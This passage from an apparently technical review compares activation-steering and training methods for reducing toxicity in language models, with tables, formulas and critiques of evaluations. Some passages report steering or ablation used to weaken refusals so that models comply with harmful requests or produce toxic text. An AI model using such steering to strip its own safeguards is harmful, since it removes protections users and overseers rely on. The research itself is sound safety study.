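Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *CausalDetox*, using vectors from ToxiGen and testing them on the Implicit Hate Corpus and ParaDetox. They steered individual attention heads instead of whole activations. Attention heads are parallel units, typically 32 per layer in these models, that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each head produces its own small vector, z.

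To choose heads, they used the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a measure from the study of causation. For a feature that is either present or absent, it is

PNS = P(toxic with the feature, and not toxic without it)

Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so the method estimates a lower bound from ordinary labelled texts. For each head, it fits a linear model:

predicted toxicity = β₀ + β·z + γ·c

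Here c is a 32-number summary of the heads' activations, meant to capture what they have in common, such as topic and style. Let sᵢ be the amount by which the head's output shifts the prediction for text i from its average, and tᵢ the shift due to c. The head's score is then

score = Σ(sᵢ² + 2sᵢtᵢ) / 2τ²

where τ² is the variance of the linear model's errors. Heads with a large effect on the prediction score highest, particularly if that effect agrees with the effect of the shared context. The score still comes from correlations, and the paper doesn't claim to have worked out the model's full causal structure.

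The steering vectors come from pairs of texts. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, wrote a polite and a toxic paraphrase of each sentence from ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus, whether or not the original was toxic. ParaDetox already contains polite rewrites by people. For each chosen head, the vector and the intervention are

v = mean(z for polite text − z for toxic text)

z′ = z + α·σ·v

where α is the strength and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v. The model then continued sentences from the test dataset, and an automatic classifier called Detoxify scored the continuations from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The last column of the table gives the drop in toxicity with the ToxiGen vector as a share of the drop with the test dataset's own vector.

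| Test data | Model | Heads, strength | No steering | ToxiGen vector | Own vector | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate | LLaMA-3-8B | 36, 5 | 0.2985 | 0.2163 | 0.2142 | 98% |
| Implicit Hate | LLaMA-3-8B | 18, 5 | 0.2985 | 0.2758 | 0.2630 | 64% |
| Implicit Hate | Mistral-7B | 18, 2 | 0.2361 | 0.1825 | 0.1787 | 93% |
| Implicit Hate | Mistral-7B | 10, 2 | 0.2361 | 0.2005 | 0.1905 | 78% |
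| ParaDetox | LLaMA-3-8B | 36, 5 | 0.4751 | 0.3634 | 0.3640 | 100% |
| ParaDetox | LLaMA-3-8B | 18, 10 | 0.4751 | 0.2993 | 0.2975 | 99% |
| ParaDetox | Mistral-7B | 5, 5 | 0.3102 | 0.2804 | 0.2477 | 48% |
| ParaDetox | Mistral-7B | 10, 5 | 0.3102 | 0.3102 | 0.3058 | 0% |

The borrowed vector usually kept most of the effect, and in LLaMA-3-8B with 36 heads it worked as well as either dataset's own vector. It did worst in Mistral-7B on ParaDetox. The 0% there means little, because ParaDetox's own vector barely worked in that setting either, but the 48% reflects a real shortfall of 0.033, about twice the reported spread of the own-vector score. The 0.002 gap in the first row is far smaller than the spread of 0.018.

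Very strong steering can lower toxicity by making the text much less fluent. When Wang and colleagues steered 72 heads of LLaMA-3-8B at strength 10 on ParaDetox, toxicity fell to 0.011, but fluency fell from 1.47 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. Steering 36 heads with the borrowed vectors avoided this problem, with fluency of 1.32 on Implicit Hate and 1.28 on ParaDetox.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the chosen heads on ToxiGen before steering. With 36 heads, this lowered toxicity slightly further, to 0.2054 on Implicit Hate and 0.3591 on ParaDetox. They compare the first figure with 0.2142, which they call the vector-transfer result but is actually the score with Implicit Hate's own vector. The transfer result is 0.2163, which is also higher than 0.2054, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

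Another oddity, which may matter more, is that the Mistral-7B row with ten heads on Implicit Hate has exactly the same toxicity and perplexity as LLaMA-3-8B has on ToxiGen in a different setting. This could be a copying error, so the 78% deserves less weight than the other results.

### Which kinds of harm did the vector connect?

If we treat ToxiGen as implicit, the ParaDetox rows measure transfer from implicit to explicit harm, and the LLaMA-3-8B results look much like what we would expect from a general direction. The Implicit Hate rows measure transfer between two implicit datasets. The paper doesn't test transfer from explicit to implicit harm, which would mean steering on ToxiGen or Implicit Hate with a vector from ParaDetox. That case matters most in practice because explicit examples are easier to collect.

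Even the first reading is doubtful, because the vectors come from Vicuna's paraphrases rather than ToxiGen's own sentences. Vicuna was instructed only to write "a toxic version" of each sentence, not to keep the hostility implied, so it may simply have added insults. It produced a valid toxic paraphrase for 88% of the ToxiGen sentences and nearly all the Implicit Hate ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to ToxiGen's toxic text being "more explicit and aggressive", which is hard to reconcile with Hartvigsen and colleagues' finding that only 1.8% of ToxiGen contains profanity.

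The Implicit Hate vector has the same weakness. If Vicuna added similar insults to both sets of sentences, both vectors would mostly represent insults, and we would expect them to be interchangeable regardless of how the model represents insinuation. Counting the offensive words in the toxic paraphrases would be a simple check. Rebuilding the vectors from pairs with no offensive words on either side would be a better one.

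The scorer is also biased towards overt toxicity. Detoxify's training data is mostly explicit, as Coalson, Bae and colleagues point out in *IF-GUIDE* (2025). A lower score on Implicit Hate could therefore mean that the model wrote fewer insults but insinuated as much as before. In one of Wang and colleagues' published examples, steering did remove a stereotype, changing a sentence about illegal immigrants coming to steal jobs into one about them seeking better opportunities, but one selected example doesn't show how often this happened.

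Human ratings could help here, and raters were told to count mild or implied hostility as toxic. Two of the paper's authors rated 60 continuations per method from LLaMA-3-8B, without knowing which method had produced each one. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 without steering to 0.184 with it. However, these averages combine all three datasets, and the test didn't include borrowed vectors. Either the figures or the description must also be wrong, because 120 yes-or-no ratings can average 0.233 or 0.242 but not 0.240.

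### One vector or several

A single vector might work on average but miss some kinds of toxicity, so Wang and colleagues computed a separate vector for each prompt from the most similar pairs in their data. They then mixed in a quarter of the overall vector. On ToxiGen, with 36 heads of LLaMA-3-8B, the best version used 256 similar pairs and had a toxicity of 0.173, compared with 0.183 for the overall vector alone. Toxicity was higher with 64 pairs (0.236) and 128 pairs (0.222). Tailoring the vector to the prompt therefore reduced toxicity only slightly, though vectors from small samples are noisier, which could hide a real benefit.

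They also report that shuffling the polite texts among the retrieved pairs removed almost the whole effect, which they take as evidence that the matching matters. But shuffling should change nothing under the formula they give. If two polite texts have values of 1 and 2 along some dimension, and their toxic partners have 5 and 8, the differences are −4 and −6, which average −5. After swapping the polite texts, the differences are −3 and −7, which also average −5. So the test must have differed from its description, perhaps because the method weights similar pairs more heavily. Matched pairs are still useful, but because they give the two groups the same topics, not because the texts are subtracted pair by pair.

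In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) found a larger benefit from using several vectors in GPT-2 Large. They trained five probes on Wikipedia discussion comments from the Jigsaw collection, one for each of four categories and a fifth for toxic comments that fit none of them. At each step of generation, the method subtracts the category vector most similar to the current activations, or does nothing if no vector has a positive similarity. They compared this with using a single toxicity vector, as in Lee and colleagues' earlier experiment. The table shows toxicity scores for prompts grouped by their dominant type.

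| Type of prompt | Training comments of that type | No steering | One vector | Category vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 8,449 | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 7,877 | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 478 | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The single vector lowered toxicity by 32% for identity hate and 41% for threats, compared with 48% for obscenity. Cho and colleagues conclude that it failed on identity hate and threats because the training data contained few examples of them, but "failed" is too strong. Their explanation is also incomplete, because insults were nearly as common in training as obscenity, yet switching to category vectors almost halved the remaining toxicity for insults and hardly changed it for obscenity. The single vector pointed most strongly towards obscene words, so it may not have captured whatever else makes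 a text toxic.

We would expect roughly this result from a family of related directions. It applies to implicit harm only by analogy, because most of the categories describe what the abuse is about or how crude it is. The two methods also differ in more than the number of vectors, since only the category method has an option not to steer.

The number of directions researchers find can also depend on the size of the sparse autoencoder they use. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B with features from two sparse autoencoders, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. Steering with the best single feature from the larger autoencoder left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the best one from the smaller. When the researchers combined the larger autoencoder's toxicity features into one vector, the gap shrank to 0.01. The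 larger autoencoder had apparently split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Finding separate features for explicit and implicit harm would therefore not prove that a model handles them separately, since a smaller autoencoder might merge them.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found no usable direction for toxicity. Their paper, *From Directions to Cones*, mainly studies how models represent truth, but an appendix describes a similar experiment on toxicity. They computed a difference-in-means direction from ToxiGen and ablated it. The model no longer refused outright, but it still didn't write toxic text. They computed a second direction by comparing a model that writes toxic text with one that doesn't, but ablating it made the output unintelligible.

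The appendix gives no scores, so it is hard to know how much weight this result deserves. It doesn't necessarily contradict the success with ToxiGen vectors in LLaMA-3-8B, because Wang and colleagues were trying to make toxic output milder, while Yu and colleagues were trying to get toxic output from a model that tended to refuse. Yu and colleagues' direction seems to have affected the wording of refusals more than the model's underlying tendency to refuse, much as Zhao and colleagues' steering separated refusal from the recognition of harm.

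### Methods built from overt toxicity

The transfer table has no cases that start from overt toxicity. Other studies do start there, but few measure the effect on implied hostility. To find toxicity features, Goyal and colleagues fed their autoencoders a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. They took the features that fired most strongly or on the most tokens, then discarded any that looked irrelevant. Steering with one of these features reduced GPT-2 Small's toxicity score almost to zero, but nearly all the output became incoherent. In Gemma-2-2B, steering lowered the score to 0.11 and left the output about as fluent as before.

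These scores also come from Detoxify, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing features may miss context-dependent toxicity. Another test suggests that the features track offensive words more than hostile ideas. They asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B questions such as why racial slurs are harmful. When they applied steering to individual tokens, the model answered much as usual but censored or garbled some of the offensive words. This is useful for removing profanity, but it gives little reason to expect the same features to suppress an insinuation made in ordinary words.

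Coalson and colleagues did measure implicit toxicity, using a method that changes how a model trains. They first collected prompts with toxic completions, which they identified with Detoxify, and others with harmless completions. For each token in the training text, they then estimated how much learning to predict it would make the toxic completions likelier relative to the harmless ones. The method flags up to 2% of the tokens and trains the model to avoid them:

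loss = −Σ log P(ordinary tokens) + Σ log P(flagged tokens)

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the ordinary tokens and lowers that of the flagged ones. The researchers scored the resulting models' output with Detoxify and with a classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen to recognise implicit toxicity. For each prompt, they took the worst score from 25 continuations. The table shows how much each method lowered the average of these worst scores for Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model.

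| Method | How it works | Detoxify score | Implicit-toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filtering | Removes training documents containing banned words | −22% | −18% |
| Toxicity filtering | Removes training documents that Detoxify flags | −36% | −26% |
| Preference training | Trains the finished model on people's preferences for non-toxic text | −25% | −27% |
| Reward-guided generation | Uses a second model to steer the choice of words | −72% | −48% |
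| IF-Guide | Penalises the flagged training tokens | −80% | −55% |

IF-Guide reduced the Detoxify score about fivefold and the implicit-toxicity score 2.2-fold. So an intervention based on mostly overt examples can also lower an implicit-toxicity score, though by less. Part of the difference may be because Detoxify both selected the toxic examples and scored the results.

Word filtering can only find documents that contain listed words, yet it reduced the implicit score almost as much as the Detoxify score. Removing abusive documents may also remove much of the insinuation that accompanies the abuse. Alternatively, the implicit classifier may flag open abuse as well as insinuation, so its score would fall when a model swears less. Running the implicit classifier only on continuations with no overt abuse would help to distinguish these explanations.

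Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, studied DExperts, which works on the model's predictions instead of its activations. It combines GPT-2 Small with two fine-tuned copies, one trained on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic ones. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the score for each possible next token is

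log P = log P(original) + 1.5 × (log P(non-toxic copy) − log P(toxic copy))

DExperts raised the share of GPT-2's continuations that were safe from 95.8% to 100% on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings from the web. On prompts from ToxiGen, 98.5% of continuations were safe with DExperts. Surana and colleagues call the 1.5-point difference a robustness gap between explicit and implicit toxicity, and suggest that the toxic copy was trained on too little implicit hate.

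That may be right, but they don't report how often GPT-2's continuations on ToxiGen were toxic without DExperts. DExperts prevented three quarters of the toxic continuations if the rate without it would have been 6%, but none if the rate would have been 1.5%. The ToxiGen continuations could also run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave the model more chances to write something toxic.

The scores came from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, which the researchers acknowledge is imperfect at detecting implicit toxicity, so the real failure rate on ToxiGen could be higher than 1.5%. They also note that Perspective tends to flag harmless text in African American Vernacular English. A steering vector could therefore seem to reduce toxicity just by moving a model's output away from that dialect. A fair evaluation should check that the steered model can still produce harmless text in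 the dialect.

### From harmful requests to hateful statements

A direction computed from openly harmful requests can affect how a model responds to hateful statements. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three chat models and measured the side effects on a wide range of behaviours. In one set of experiments, they computed directions from harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then steered the models to comply with harmful requests. They excluded requests about hate speech and stereotyping from the data. They then asked the steered models whether they agreed with toxic statements from ToxiGen.

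Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on these statements after steering, while Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed. Weakening Llama's resistance to open requests may also have weakened its resistance to insinuation, which would be transfer from explicit to implicit harm. But Llama also became far more biased on this test after one form of steering meant to stop it contradicting the text it was given. An intervention unrelated to hate can evidently have the same side effect, so the first result is weak evidence of a shared harm direction.

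Siu and colleagues also steered the models to reduce bias. They measured "explicit bias" with ToxiGen, presumably because a model that agrees with a hateful statement endorses it openly, and "implicit bias" with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. Both labels describe the model's behaviour, whereas Hartvigsen and colleagues called ToxiGen implicit because of how its sentences express hate.

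Steering against bias had fairly small effects, below 20% even when it worked, perhaps because the models already did well. In Qwen-2.5-7B, applying the vector only to prompts that met a condition sometimes improved the BBQ result but worsened the ToxiGen result. So a vector that makes a model less likely to choose stereotyped answers doesn't necessarily make it better at rejecting other people's stereotypes.

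### Detecting harm and controlling output

A direction can be good for detection and poor for steering because the two depend on different properties. Let u be the direction and g the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the toxicity of the output fastest. For small changes,

effect of steering ≈ a(g·u)

where a is the strength. A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart harmful and harmless texts are along u, relative to their spread, and has nothing to do with g.

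Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records whether the text is hostile, but later layers don't use it, while the second controls how rude the output is. If harmless texts average (0, 0) and hostile ones average (4, 1), the difference in means points along (0.97, 0.24). This direction may detect hostility very well, but steering one unit along it changes the coordinate that controls rudeness by only 0.24.

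The attention heads that best detect toxicity aren't necessarily the ones that produce it, as Wang and colleagues' experiments show. When they switched off the 36 heads with the highest PNS scores in LLaMA-3-8B, without any steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 0.250 to 0.209. Switching off the 36 heads whose outputs best classified toxic text lowered it only to 0.239, and perplexity was almost twice as high as with the first set. Switching off just the 12 heads that classified best raised toxicity slightly.

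The sign of the effect can also differ between versions of a model. Coalson and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction between toxic and non-toxic prompts in the ordinary version of Pythia-1B, and another in the version trained with IF-Guide. In the ordinary model, changing the steering value from strongly negative to strongly positive raised toxicity from 0.47 to 0.69. In the IF-Guide model, positive values had no effect, while negative ones raised toxicity to 1.0. They infer that this model had learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. They don't report a random-vector control for this test, so the extreme scores could partly reflect the model malfunctioning under steering.

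The angle between two directions also doesn't reliably predict how well they steer. Cho and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed their category vectors apart, lowering the average cosine from about 0.36 to 0.25. Toxicity after steering was almost the same with the penalty (0.1398) as without it (0.1403). In the earlier example with 60° between the explicit and implicit directions, steering along the explicit one would move an activation only half as far along the implicit one. Whether that matters for the output depends on g.

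Conversely, steering can transfer without a shared harm direction. The activation h doesn't appear in the approximate effect of steering, a(g·u). If g is similar across prompts, adding a vector that makes a model more polite will work about equally well after an insult and after an insinuation, even if the model represents the two at right angles. The high percentages for LLaMA-3-8B therefore show that the ToxiGen vector influences output across datasets, but not that the model represents harm in those datasets along the same direction.

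Ablation is more informative because its effect does depend on the text:

effect of ablation ≈ −(h·u)(g·u)

The effect of ablating the explicit direction, u, depends on the text's score along u and the output's sensitivity to u. If implicit texts score no higher along u than matched harmless texts, ablating u should affect both about equally. A larger effect on the implicit texts would suggest that the model represents their harm partly along u and uses it when writing. For a fair test, u should come from pairs of texts that share their offensive words, and people should judge the output, since a classifier trained on insults could miss the change being tested.
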